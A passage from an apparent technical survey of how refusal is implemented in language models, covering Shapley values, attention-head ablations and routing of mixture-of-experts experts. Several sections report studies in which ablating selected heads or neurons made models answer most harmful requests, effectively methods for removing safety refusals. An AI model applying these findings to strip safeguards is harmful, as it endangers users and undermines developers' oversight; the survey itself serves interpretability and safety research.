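The table adds a case in which the two components contribute equally and independently, and one in which later layers ignore E.

| Case | Payoff with D only | Payoff with E only | Payoff with both | Effect of ablating D | Shapley values of D and E | Interaction |
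|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Or | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | −1 |
| And | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | +1 |
| Additive | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |
| E unused | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |

In the last case, E gets a value of 0 no matter how active it is on harmful prompts. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) lists this as one of three conditions that together single out the Shapley value. A component that never changes the payoff gets zero, components that always make the same difference get equal values, and if two payoffs are added together, so are each component's values. The values also sum to the payoff of the full set. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proved that attention weights cannot be Shapley values for any payoff if some tokens receive more attention than others.

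With only two components, the Shapley value adds no information to the tests of necessity and sufficiency. D's value is the average of the effect of removing D from the full pair, which tests necessity, and the effect of supplying D alone, which tests sufficiency. The interaction is the first effect minus the second. With more components, these tests cover only the largest and smallest coalitions, while the Shapley value also averages over those in between.

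A negative interaction does not prove redundancy. In the counterweight example, the payoff, in units of refusal margin, is 4 with A alone, 0 with C alone and 2 with both. The interaction is −2, but the Shapley values are 3 for A and −1 for C. Two redundant components would both have positive values, so a researcher needs both the values and the interaction to distinguish redundancy from a counterweight.

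### Estimating the values

A set of $n$ components has $2^n$ coalitions, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$ for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Researchers therefore sample random orders of the components. Each order gives one estimate for every component and requires about one payoff measurement per component. In the "or" case, a component's contribution is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so 100 orders would give a standard error of 0.05. For 144 heads and 500 prompts, that would take about 7 million runs. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky warn that the error bounds on such estimates can be quite loose.

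Earlier studies reduced the computation by sampling selectively. Ghorbani and Zou's *Neuron Shapley* (2020) estimated values for parts of vision models, using fewer samples for parts whose values were already clear enough. Held and Yang's *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) adapted the method to the 144 heads of XLM-R, a multilingual model. It valued heads by their contribution to accuracy on 512 examples and removed those whose values were very likely negative. Removing 18 heads this way raised accuracy at labeling parts of speech in Chinese from 50.2% to 62.6%, while removing 18 chosen by a gradient-based ranking lowered it to 48.9%. The gradient-based ranking did not account for whether a head helped or hurt, which probably explains much of the difference.

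Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, estimated Shapley values for attention heads in BERT and RoBERTa on 67 grammatical constructions. Ablating the ten heads with the highest values, 7% of the total, greatly reduced accuracy at recognizing grammatical sentences. This shows that these heads mattered as a group, but it does not test whether Shapley values identify important heads better than ablating one head at a time would.

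Newer methods estimate interactions as well. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers multiple-choice questions about American history. They set random subsets of heads to zero, recorded the accuracy $f(S)$ with the remaining heads $S$, and trained a simpler model to predict accuracy from the subset. From this model they extracted a coefficient for each important set of heads $T$:

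$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{S} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} f(S)$$

For a pair of heads, $4F(T)$ is the interaction term averaged over all possible states of the other heads. In the "or" example $F(\{D,E\})$ is −1/4, and in the "and" example it is +1/4. We can also calculate the Shapley values from the coefficients $F(T)$, so they need no additional runs.

Butler and colleagues analyzed three layers at a time, from the beginning, middle and end of the model. They used the coefficients to decide which heads to keep, and the pruned models were consistently more accurate than those pruned with a method that gives each head a fixed weight and ignores interactions. Interactions between heads in the same layer mattered more in later layers. They tested only one subject and removed heads by setting them to zero, so the results may not generalize to refusal.

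### Shapley-style scores for experts and refusal

Some recent methods use Shapley's formula without measuring what happens when components are removed. *SHAPE* (2026) scores experts for pruning by recording which ones the router selects together and dividing credit equally among them. It does not rerun the model with experts removed, and it explicitly does not aim to recover the exact Shapley value. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) scores heads by how varied their attention patterns are, individually and in pairs. Both scores are correlational. An unused component gets zero only if the payoff measures the behavior of interest, so an expert that the router often selects could score highly under *SHAPE* even if later layers did not use its output.

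Researchers do not seem to have applied interventional Shapley values to refusal yet. The closest methods work on attention heads. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes an earlier score, Ships, which measures how much the probability of refusal falls when a single head is ablated. A companion algorithm, Sahara, uses a greedy search to build a set of heads with a large combined effect. Searching over sets can reveal redundancy, but in the "or" case ablating D or E alone has no effect, so a greedy search has no basis for adding either one. If D happened to be added, adding E would then show an effect.

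Testing every coalition could be feasible with few candidate components. Ten components form 1,024 coalitions, so 100 harmful prompts would require 102,400 runs. The researcher could then calculate every Shapley value and interaction without sampling error from the choice of coalitions. However, any backup component outside the chosen ten would keep working and could hide their importance.

### Objections to Shapley values

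Most coalitions put the model in a state it never enters in normal use. When components are added in a random order, half of the coalitions contain fewer than half of the components. A model with most of its heads set to zero probably cannot write a coherent reply, let alone a refusal. Heads the model needs for basic grammar would then get credit for refusal, because restoring them makes refusal possible again.

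Held and Yang's solution was to stop removing heads once fewer than 50% remained. This keeps the model closer to its normal state but changes the scores. Suppose D and E are two of 144 heads, and we average only the contributions measured before half of the heads are gone. D's score falls to about 1/4 in the "or" case and rises to about 3/4 in the "and" case, because D is now usually removed while E is still working. The truncated scores fall between Shapley values and single-ablation scores. They distinguish "or" from "and", but they no longer add up to the total payoff.

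Another option is to replace each absent component's activations with its activations on a matched harmless prompt. The empty coalition then resembles an ordinary compliant run, and the full coalition is an ordinary refusal. The coalitions in between still mix activations from two prompts, but they are less likely to leave the model unable to write coherent text.

A deeper objection is that dividing credit equally is a convention, not a discovery about the model. Suppose that D normally triggers refusal and that E stays inactive unless D is ablated. The model refuses with D alone, with E alone and with both, so the payoffs are the same as in the "or" case and each component gets 1/2, even though only D triggers refusal in the intact model. These payoffs alone can't distinguish a true "or" from this kind of preemption. Correlational evidence is useful here, because recording E's activation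 during an ordinary refusal would distinguish them.

A Shapley value of 1/2 does not predict the result of any particular ablation. Ablating D alone has an effect of 0 in the "or" case and 1 in the "and" case. Butler and colleagues note that in earlier tests on input features, Shapley-based scores predicted a model's outputs worse than a constant guess. Equal credit could still be reasonable for deciding which components to protect, since either of two redundant components can preserve refusal if the other fails. But a developer who plans to delete specific components should measure the effect of deleting them together.

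Like any ablation result, Shapley values also depend on the value that replaces an absent component. Ahmad and colleagues point out that this replacement can remove a different amount of the signal on each prompt. Researchers who choose different replacement values could therefore calculate different Shapley values for the same components without making a mistake.

Researchers also have to choose what it means for a component to be present. In the earlier example, the trigger G contributes 0.025 to the refusal margin directly and 2.0 through the amplifier A. If A recomputes its output when G is absent, the Shapley values are 1.025 for G and 1.0 for A. They add up to the total of 2.025, unlike the two patching effects. If the researcher instead holds A at its original activation whenever it is present, the values are 0.025 and 2.0, the same as direct logit attribution. The first version is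 better for predicting how the model responds to damage, because A would lose its input if G were removed. Researchers can show which version they used by publishing the payoffs for the main coalitions alongside the Shapley values.

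## Attention heads that carry, trigger or merely accompany refusal

An attention head's activity can correlate with refusal for three reasons. The head may carry the signal, contributing much of the final push toward a refusing first word. It may trigger refusal by activating later heads while contributing little to the output itself. Or it may merely accompany refusal, responding to harmful prompts without affecting the reply. Researchers have found candidates for all three roles, but mostly by measuring effects inside the model, and ablating a single head has seldom changed what a model writes.

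### A candidate trigger in Qwen3-8B

Frank looked for triggers in Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with 1,152 attention heads. The prompts for this model concerned Chinese political censorship, not harmful requests. Frank paired each sensitive question with a control of the same form. For example, the control for "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" was "What happened at the Berlin Wall in 1989?"

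An earlier study by Frank suggested that models detect a sensitive topic in one step and determine the response in a later one. Linear probes detected political sensitivity in four models with 93.8–99.0% accuracy, even on question categories left out of the probes' training data. Yet Qwen2.5-7B gave propaganda in 94% of its replies, while GLM-4-9B gave accurate answers in 88%.

To find heads involved in this step, Frank first used direct logit attribution, which measures how much each head contributes directly to the refusal margin. The top-ranked head was in the last layer. Head 17 in layer 17 (L17.H17) ranked only 149th on an initial set of 24 pairs and 292nd on a larger set of 120. Frank then weakened the direction associated with sensitive prompts in each candidate head, and L17.H17 ranked sixth. Frank used activation patching to test the ten highest-ranked heads from this second test.

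The outcome measure for patching was the probability of the model's reply to the control question. Let $\ell(c)$ be the average negative log-probability per token of that reply after the control question, and $\ell(s)$ the same quantity when the model reads the sensitive question instead. A higher value means that the model finds the reply less likely. Let $h \leftarrow c$ mean that head $h$ has its activation from the control question, and $h \leftarrow s$ the reverse. With each difference averaged over the pairs,

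$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\ell(s) - \ell(s;\, h \leftarrow c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{\ell(c;\, h \leftarrow s) - \ell(c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)}$$

L17.H17 had the highest combined score of the ten heads, with a necessity of 1.13% and a sufficiency of 0.34%. To check whether this could be chance, Frank randomly reversed the signs of the measured effects 10,000 times. None of the ten heads matched that score in any trial, so the effect is tiny but probably real.

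Frank also found that setting L17.H17's output to zero reduced the direct contributions of five out of six later heads and increased that of the sixth. In a smaller check on 20 pairs, removing L17.H17 weakened later heads by an average of 10.5%, compared with 3.9% for ten random heads at similar depths. One of the random heads reached 7.7%, so L17.H17 stands out, but not by a huge margin.

Frank calls L17.H17 a gate, an earlier component whose state influences whether later ones begin pushing toward refusal. The later heads that strengthen this push are amplifiers. These roles resemble those of the trigger G and amplifier A in the earlier example, where G's direct logit attribution was close to zero. Frank treats a head as a likely amplifier if patching shows that it is necessary but not very sufficient. This rule seems doubtful, because patching in A's activation from a harmful prompt would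 raise the refusal margin almost as much as patching in G's. Ablating L17.H17 gives better evidence that the later heads depend on it.

The gate attends mainly to the sensitive word in a political question, and to punctuation in the controls. The amplifiers attend mostly to formatting and position tokens. A researcher who scored heads by their attention to sensitive words would probably find the gate and miss the amplifiers. For the gate, a correlational score might have worked better than direct logit attribution.

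The evidence that L17.H17 triggers refusal has two weaknesses. Frank patched only ten heads, so a stronger gate may be among the other 1,142. The outcome measure also doesn't separate the model's refusal policy from the subject of the question. Even a model that censors nothing is unlikely to answer a question about Tiananmen Square with a reply about the Berlin Wall, so a head that only passes on which event the question concerns could appear both necessary and sufficient.

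Qwen3-8B also refused only 9 of the 120 sensitive questions, 8 of them about Tiananmen Square. It answered most of the others, sometimes evasively or with a political slant. The results are therefore evidence about how the model processes politically sensitive questions, but only weak evidence about how it refuses.

### From internal effects to generated replies

Frank's tests of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B are more relevant to refusal because they paired 120 harmful requests with harmless ones of similar form. The table compares the leading candidates in the three models.

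| Model | Candidate gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened by removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | L17.H17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | L13.H7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | L13.H2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The effects are larger than in Qwen3-8B, but they did not carry over to the models' replies. Ablating Phi-4-mini's gate, the head mentioned earlier, left all 30 refusals intact. In Gemma-2-2B, a much broader intervention on the candidate heads reduced refusals only from 30 to 29 of 30.

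Larger groups of heads did matter in Phi-4-mini. Human raters judged 33 replies from each version of the model without knowing which heads Frank had ablated.

| Heads ablated in Phi-4-mini | Replies judged to be refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| The gate | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in a later layer | 30 of 33 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |
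| A mixed group of 26 heads | 14 of 33 |

The drop from 33 refusals to 8 is too large to be chance, so refusal in this model depends on heads in several layers together. The group of 26 had a smaller effect than the group of ten, perhaps because it included heads that work against refusal. None of the groups was a random set of ten heads, so a similar amount of damage to any heads might have reduced refusal. The raters judged only whether each reply was a refusal, so they might have counted broken replies as non-refusals.

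Frank then checked whether an internal signal could predict these changes in behavior. Across 96 replies from ablated models, the change along a direction associated with harmful prompts had a correlation of 0.43 with refusal. After Frank removed the average differences between the groups of ablated heads, the correlation was −0.09, though this estimate is imprecise because there was little variation within most groups. The signal distinguished ablations with large effects from those with small ones, but it did not predict which prompts the model would stop refusing.

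Frank screened nine more models with up to 72 billion parameters, and the necessity of the leading heads ranged from 1.0% to 4.7%. These screens did not test later heads or generated replies. Their results also depended on the number of prompts. In a Llama model, the leading candidate was in layer 13 when the screen used 16 prompt pairs and in layer 27 when it used 120.

### Single-head ablation since Ships

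The idea that refusal might depend on one head gained support from Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, who introduced the Ships score. For a harmful request $q$ and a head $h$, it is

$$\text{Ships}(q, h) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid q)\,\|\,p_{-h}(\cdot \mid q)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the model's prediction for the next token, and $p_{-h}$ is the prediction with the head ablated. Zhou and colleagues reasoned that an aligned model nearly always begins with a refusal, so any large change is probably a move toward compliance. But the score measures any kind of change, so a head whose removal makes the model incoherent could also rank highly.

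In the first results, ablating the highest-scoring head for each request led Llama-2-7b-chat to answer 64% of harmful requests, up from 4%. Vicuna-7b, also built on Llama 2, answered 55%, up from 27%.

These results came from an unusual form of ablation, in which the head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens it can attend to. Zhou and colleagues also tried shrinking a head's output almost to zero. When they chose one to five heads in Llama-2-7b-chat for a whole dataset, spreading attention evenly raised the share of harmful requests answered by 58 to 72 percentage points, while shrinking the output never raised it by more than 3 points. The two methods' top-ten lists had almost no heads in common.

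Zhou and colleagues conclude that the important heads extract information about harm from the prompt. Another possibility is what Li and Janson call spoofing. A head with even attention still writes to the residual stream, but it writes an average of the whole prompt, which could give later layers false information. If refusal depended on the head's usual contribution, shrinking that contribution almost to zero should have weakened refusal too, although Zhou and colleagues suggest that redundancy could hide the importance of some heads when their output shrinks. Applying both forms of ablation to the same heads would help to decide between these explanations.

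The aligned model remained nearly as safe when its attention weights were replaced with those from before its safety training. So even if refusal depends on a head, safety training may not have changed that head much. The head may supply general information about the prompt that other parts of the model learned to use for refusal.

Later studies of single heads have mostly found much weaker effects. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), ablating individual heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B did not reduce refusal, and removing an entire attention layer left it at 100%. The researchers suspected a bug, but the ablations had changed the next-token logits considerably, so they were working. Refusal fell to zero in some of the most severe tests, such as removing all attention, but only because the model was producing gibberish. Counting refusals automatically would have made these tests look like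 successful ablations of a refusal mechanism.

Studies that remove groups of heads disagree. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reports almost no loss of refusal after removing heads ranked by their attention, and attributes this to redundancy. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) instead ranked heads by how closely their outputs align with the refusal direction, and reports that removing a small number defeated the model's safeguards. The rankings may explain the difference, since attention shows where a head gets information and output alignment is closer to what the head does with it. The studies also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

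Heads may also be the wrong components to focus on. *SafeSeek* used optimization to search Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for small sets of components whose removal weakens safety. The intact model gave unsafe replies to 0.8% of harmful prompts. This rose to 60.2% when 8.9% of the heads were removed, and to 96.1% when 0.3% of the neurons were removed. Removing the heads also lowered accuracy on a standard test of general knowledge by 10.4 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for the neurons. In this model, refusal seems to depend more specifically on a small set of neurons than on any set of heads the search found.

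Some heads work against refusal. Yin and colleagues used a probe to find such heads in reasoning models, and report that ablating 3% of them reduced the rate of harmful outputs to below 10%. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) likewise reduced compliance with jailbreaks by removing selected heads, while mostly preserving behavior on benign prompts. Reducing or increasing the same heads' outputs had weak and inconsistent effects, which poorly predicted the effect of removing the heads entirely.

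The same study found that jailbreaks drew attention away from the harmful request and toward the text around it. The shift was just as large when the model refused, so it accompanied jailbreaks without explaining which ones succeeded. The most effective way to choose heads for removal was a different simple measure, the change in the length of each head's output vector. Simple activity measures can evidently suggest useful candidates, but it took ablation to find out which measure did.

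### Detection heads and refusal heads

Many researchers divide heads into those that recognize harm and those that produce the refusal. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, scored the two groups separately in six models. They used 51 pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as "bomb" in one and "model" in the other. A head's detection score is the extra attention that the last token of the prompt pays to the changed word when that word is harmful:

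$$D_h = \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^h_{\text{last},\,\text{word}}(x_{\text{harm}}) - \alpha^h_{\text{last},\,\text{word}}(x_{\text{neutral}})\right]$$

The refusal score uses the model's replies. The researchers averaged the residual stream over each reply and subtracted the average for neutral prompts from the average for harmful ones, which gives a direction $d_\ell$ at each layer. A head's score is how strongly its average output $o_h$ during replies to harmful prompts aligns with this direction:

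$$R_h = \mathbb{E}\left[o_h(y_{\text{harm}}) \cdot d_\ell\right]$$

Both scores are correlational and share the weaknesses of attention scores and of SteerMoE's expert ranking. A detection head may copy no useful information from the token "bomb", and a refusal head may only help complete a refusal that other components have already determined.

Chu and colleagues then tested whether the refusal heads depend on the detection heads. Removing detection heads sharply reduced the refusal heads' contribution to the refusal direction, while removing random heads had little effect. They also swapped the detection heads' outputs between harmful and neutral prompts. The table shows how much of the difference in the refusal heads' contribution each swap explained.

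| Model | Harmful prompt with neutral detection outputs | Neutral prompt with harmful detection outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.7% | 18.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.5% | 59.8% |

This is good evidence that information passes from detection heads to refusal heads in at least five of the models. But the detection heads are far from the only source. The first column measures necessity, and even in Mistral about 65% of the difference remained after the exchange. Sufficiency was higher than necessity in every model, as we would expect if other components could supply much of the same information. Llama-3 has heads that meet the definition of harm detectors, yet its refusal heads barely changed when the outputs of these detectors were replaced with their outputs on a neutral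 prompt.

The detection heads seem to respond to more than alarming words. In the three models that Chu and colleagues checked, harmless prompts designed to look harmful produced about 26–34% as much signal as harmful prompts. Difficult math problems produced even less, so the heads are not simply responding to hard or unusual input.

Chu and colleagues also increased the outputs of detection heads, refusal heads and, in some models, a set of neurons. The average share of safe replies to adversarial prompts rose from 43.2% to 69.7%. But five of the six models also refused more harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. In Mistral, the refusal rate on these prompts rose from 31.6% to 48.3%. The edit therefore strengthened both the tendency to refuse and the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and the results do not separate the two effects.

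In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) used jailbreaks to sort heads, much as SAFEx did with experts. They compared head activity in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on requests that the models refused and on jailbroken versions that they answered. About 10,000 jailbreak prompts yielded only 378 such pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3, because successful jailbreaks were rare.

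Some heads, mostly in early layers, became much less active under jailbreaks. Others, in the middle layers, stayed active or became more active even though the model complied, so their activity is not enough to cause refusal. When the researchers intervened on eight heads from the first group, the rate of unsafe replies to requests the model normally refused rose from 0% to over 95%. Removing heads from the second group weakened the internal signal of harm in the middle layers, but this does not show that refusal depends on those heads.

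Yin, Han and Li used the persistent activity to detect harmful prompts, and their detector performed competitively with other methods. A head can therefore be useful for monitoring even if protecting it would do little to preserve refusal. Ranking heads only by their activity on harmful prompts would put both groups on the same list.

A head that contributes to refusal may not be specific to safety. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Some heads aligned with both kinds of refusal and others with only one. Ablating the heads specific to knowledge-based refusal usually reduced the internal signal for that kind of refusal more than ablating random heads did. The shared heads may relate more to declining in general than to recognizing danger.

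### Heads that are active together

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, tested whether clusters of co-active heads affect general next-token prediction. The tests did not measure safety.

Xu gives three interpretations of a cluster of co-activating heads, which co-activation alone can't distinguish. The heads may perform a function together, in which case removing them should damage it. They may respond to a shared input or routing pattern while contributing little, or only what other components can replace. Or they may all add a similar bias that the rest of the network compensates for, in which case removing them might even improve the model's predictions.

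For each of 2,000 text samples, Xu recorded the largest attention weight that each head placed on any token, and marked whether it was above or below that head's median. A statistical model then estimated how strongly each pair of heads was linked, and a clustering algorithm grouped the heads. Xu chose one cluster per test, partly by how well it matched known types of head, such as those that attend to the previous token. Finally, Xu set the cluster's outputs to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random sets of heads of the same size.

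The table shows the change in loss. Loss is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. Of the three models, only OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model.

| Model and text | Heads in cluster | Change in loss, cluster removed | Average change, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, artificial repeated text | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 |
| Pythia 1B, artificial repeated text | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 |
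| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 |
| Pythia 1B, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMoE, natural text, samples used to find the cluster | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 |
| OLMoE, natural text, other samples | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 |

Xu counts the four tests of OLMo and Pythia as passes, but the strength of the evidence varies. On artificial text, OLMo predicted the right token only 1% of the time even before the ablation, so the ablation had little working behavior to damage. The clearest result is for OLMo on natural text, where accuracy fell from 27.8% to 10.4%. All ten heads in that cluster were in the first two layers, while the random heads apparently came from the whole model, so part of the difference may reflect the general importance of early layers.

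In OLMoE, the most informative case, clustering on all the natural text found no meaningful groups, so Xu divided the samples into four sets by similarity of expert routing and clustered each separately. In one set, the clusters matched the known types of head 3.05 standard deviations better than clusters from random divisions of the samples, and none of the ten random divisions did as well. Yet removing the chosen cluster improved the loss, and by more on samples outside the set, so the model did not need the cluster to make good predictions, even though the statistical evidence for it was convincing.

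Xu recommends the correct token's logit as the main measure of damage. On the samples used to find the OLMoE cluster, this logit fell by 1.52. Xu describes that as the wrong direction, but a fall is what would be expected of a real circuit. The lower loss is more convincing. A logit can fall while the token becomes more probable, if the logits of other tokens fall further.

The same point weakens the result for Pythia on natural text. The correct token's logit fell by 3.00, and Xu suggests that later components partly made up for the missing heads. But the loss rose by only 0.05, so the average log-probability of the correct token hardly changed. Accuracy did fall, from 27.9% to 21.1%, which suggests the heads had some effect.

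Xu also tested earlier training checkpoints of the models to see whether heads become important when their attention patterns appear. In OLMo, after 2 billion tokens of training, the heads that would later attend to the first token showed no sign of doing so, yet removing them reduced accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than removing random heads. In Pythia, after about 1 billion tokens, the heads that attend to the previous token already had a strong attention pattern, but removing them improved the loss. A recognizable attention pattern was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a group of heads to matter.

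## Routing frequency and the causal importance of experts

The router's selections show which experts run when a model refuses a request. Findings differ, however, on whether how often the router selects an expert is a good predictor of what changing that expert will do.

### What the router responds to

A router multiplies a token's residual-stream vector $h$ by a matrix $P$ and selects the experts with the highest scores in $Ph$. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) shows that because this operation is linear, tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores. Routing therefore depends on whatever the vector represents, including the word and the topic of the text. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) cites a study that reconstructed input tokens from expert selections alone with 91.2% accuracy. Harmful and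 harmless prompts contain different words, so their routing will differ even if no expert affects refusal.

Routing also reflects different things at different depths. The code-generation study found that the token's identity dominates routing in the input layers but not in the middle ones. Wang and colleagues placed the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in computer code. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the two uses activated many of the same experts, but the overlap shrank in later layers. Routing also differs between models. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) notes that Mixtral's developers reported little specialization by subject, while OLMoE's found clearer patterns for both subject and vocabulary.

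Training shapes routing too. Developers often add a balancing loss, which penalizes the router for using some experts much more than others. Wang and colleagues analyzed its effect by writing each token's vector as $h_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is common to all tokens and $\xi_i$ is specific to one. Under simplifying assumptions, a router that balances well must satisfy

$$P\mu \approx c\,\mathbf{1}$$

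The common part then adds the same amount $c$ to every expert's score, so it does not affect which experts the router selects. The researchers found signs of this in the deeper layers of gpt-oss-20b, but not in two models trained without a balancing loss. A signal that a request is harmful might be present at every token of a prompt. If balancing led the router to ignore such a signal, refusal could depend on the signal while routing frequencies barely changed. The researchers did not test this.

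Routing on a prompt also doesn't reliably predict routing on the reply. In deeper layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts. Expert use diverged only as the model answered the question. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers raised the loss on prompts by less than 10%, but raised it substantially on replies. A study that counts routing only on prompts could miss experts that help produce a refusal.

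### Zeroing an expert and rerouting its tokens

Researchers can disable an expert by setting its output to zero or by preventing the router from selecting it. *Don't Skip the Baseline* (2026) makes a similar distinction between expert skipping, which runs fewer experts, and expert rerouting, which runs different ones. Let $T$ be the set of selected experts, with weights $g_i$ and outputs $y_i$. The layer produces

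$$o = h + \sum_{i \in T} g_i\,y_i$$

Zeroing expert $e$ leaves its slot empty. Rerouting gives the slot to a replacement $r$, the expert with the next-highest score. If the other weights stay the same, the two interventions change the layer's output by

$$\Delta_{\text{zero}} = -g_e\,y_e, \qquad \Delta_{\text{reroute}} = -g_e\,y_e + g_r\,y_r$$

Suppose expert $e$ adds 2 to the refusal margin. Zeroing it lowers the margin by 2. Rerouting sends the token to a replacement expert, so if the replacement adds 1.8, the margin falls by only 0.2. If the replacement promotes compliance and contributes −1, the margin falls by 3. Zeroing therefore measures the expert's contribution, while rerouting measures how far the margin falls when the expert is unavailable, which also depends on the replacement.

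The remaining experts' weights also matter. *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of disabling the same half of each model's experts, those with the lowest activation in each layer. The table shows the resulting perplexity in three instruction-tuned models.

| Model | Intact | Rerouted, weights recomputed | Rerouted, original probabilities as weights | Zeroed | Zeroed, other weights scaled to sum to 1 |
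|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 10.89 | 232.77 | 352.42 | 798.58 | 16,072.70 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 9.00 | 45.20 | 16.64 | 17.21 | 258,621.64 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8.01 | 10.90 | 111.84 | 11.23 | 11.54 |

Scaling up the remaining weights destroyed the first two models, which were trained with weights that sum to less than 1. It did little harm in Qwen3, which uses that scaling in training. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, ordinary rerouting did more damage than zeroing, but rerouting with the original probabilities did about as much damage as zeroing. The extra damage evidently came from the change in weights, not from the replacement experts.

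If a model stops refusing after researchers disable some experts, the cause could be the loss of those experts, the influence of their replacements or a change in the scale of the whole layer. The choice of general-ability test also matters. In *What We Keep of What We Forget*, Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) replaced a quarter of the experts in three models with their average outputs, which is equivalent to mean ablation. The models kept 92–97% of their accuracy on multiple-choice questions but only 5–65% of their scores on math problems that require a written solution. A refusal is also a written reply, so good multiple-choice accuracy is weak evidence that an edited model can still write one.

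### Sixty tests of routing and activity scores

Engmann and colleagues tested whether four pruning scores predict how much an expert matters. They examined five layers, ranging from the first expert layer to the last, in each of OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. This gave 60 combinations of score, layer and model, which they call cells.

For each cell, they took 200 token positions from Wikipedia text. At each position, they listed the experts that the router had selected and ranked them by the score. They set the output of the highest-ranked expert to zero and recorded the change in next-token loss, then did the same for the lowest-ranked. If the score is a good guide, the first change should usually be larger. They summarized the 200 differences with a version of Cohen's $d$:

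$$d = \frac{\text{mean}\left(\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{high}} - \Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{low}}\right)}{\text{standard deviation of the same differences}}$$

Testing 20 cells per model would produce some false positives by chance, so the researchers lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025. They also required each cell to pass a Wilcoxon test, which is less sensitive to extreme values. None of the 60 cells passed, and $d$ stayed below 0.23. If the differences followed a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.23 would mean that the higher-ranked expert mattered more at about 59% of positions.

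As a control, Engmann and colleagues ranked the experts by the weight the router gave them on the token in question, instead of by an average over the whole text. In OLMoE's last layer, this gave a $d$ of 0.231 ($p = 0.0013$), which they take as evidence that the experiment could have detected a real effect.

The contrast between the control and the other scores is less clear than it seems. In Qwen's last layer, the standard deviation of activation had a $d$ of 0.222 and passed the corrected threshold on the main test, but the researchers rejected it because its Wilcoxon $p$ was 0.036. The control's Wilcoxon $p$ of 0.019 also misses its corrected threshold of 0.01, so the control would fail if they applied the same rule strictly. The table summarizes the reported effects for each score across the 15 combinations of layer and model.

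| Score used to rank experts | Average $d$ | Effects above zero | Largest $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the router selects the expert | 0.03 | 10 of 15 | 0.163 |
| Average length of the expert's output | 0.06 | 14 of 15 | 0.157 |
| Average routing weight when selected | 0.01 | 8 of 15 | 0.129 |
| Standard deviation of activation | 0.06 | 12 of 15 | 0.222 |
| Control: routing weight on this token | 0.08 | 13 of 15 | 0.231 |

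On average, the control did only slightly better than two of the scores it was meant to outperform. The cells are not independent, so these averages are rough, but they suggest that output length and variability have a weak positive relationship with importance. With 200 positions, each estimate of $d$ has a margin of error of about 0.14, so the study would usually miss effects this small. Engmann and colleagues therefore claim only that no score gave a reliably positive effect, not that the true effects are zero. Even so, effects this weak would be of little practical use for identifying important experts from routing.

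A further analysis of Qwen suggests where the prediction fails. Across the 60 experts in each layer, routing weight correlated at 0.56–0.74 with how far removing an expert moved the residual stream. The size of that movement correlated at only 0.08–0.39 with a measure of the expert's effect on the logits. The router's weights therefore indicate fairly well how much an expert writes to the residual stream, but are a poor guide to how much later layers respond to it. The linear model of harm and topic showed the same gap between activity and downstream influence.

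### Removing seven of eight active experts

Engmann and colleagues also removed several experts at once from OLMoE, which uses eight per token in each layer. They did this one layer at a time, removing the experts with the highest weights first. In the layers they tested from 0 to 9, removing seven of the eight raised the average loss by at most 0.083, equivalent to reducing the correct token's probability by about 8%. In the last layer, it raised the loss by 0.431, equivalent to reducing that probability by about 35%.

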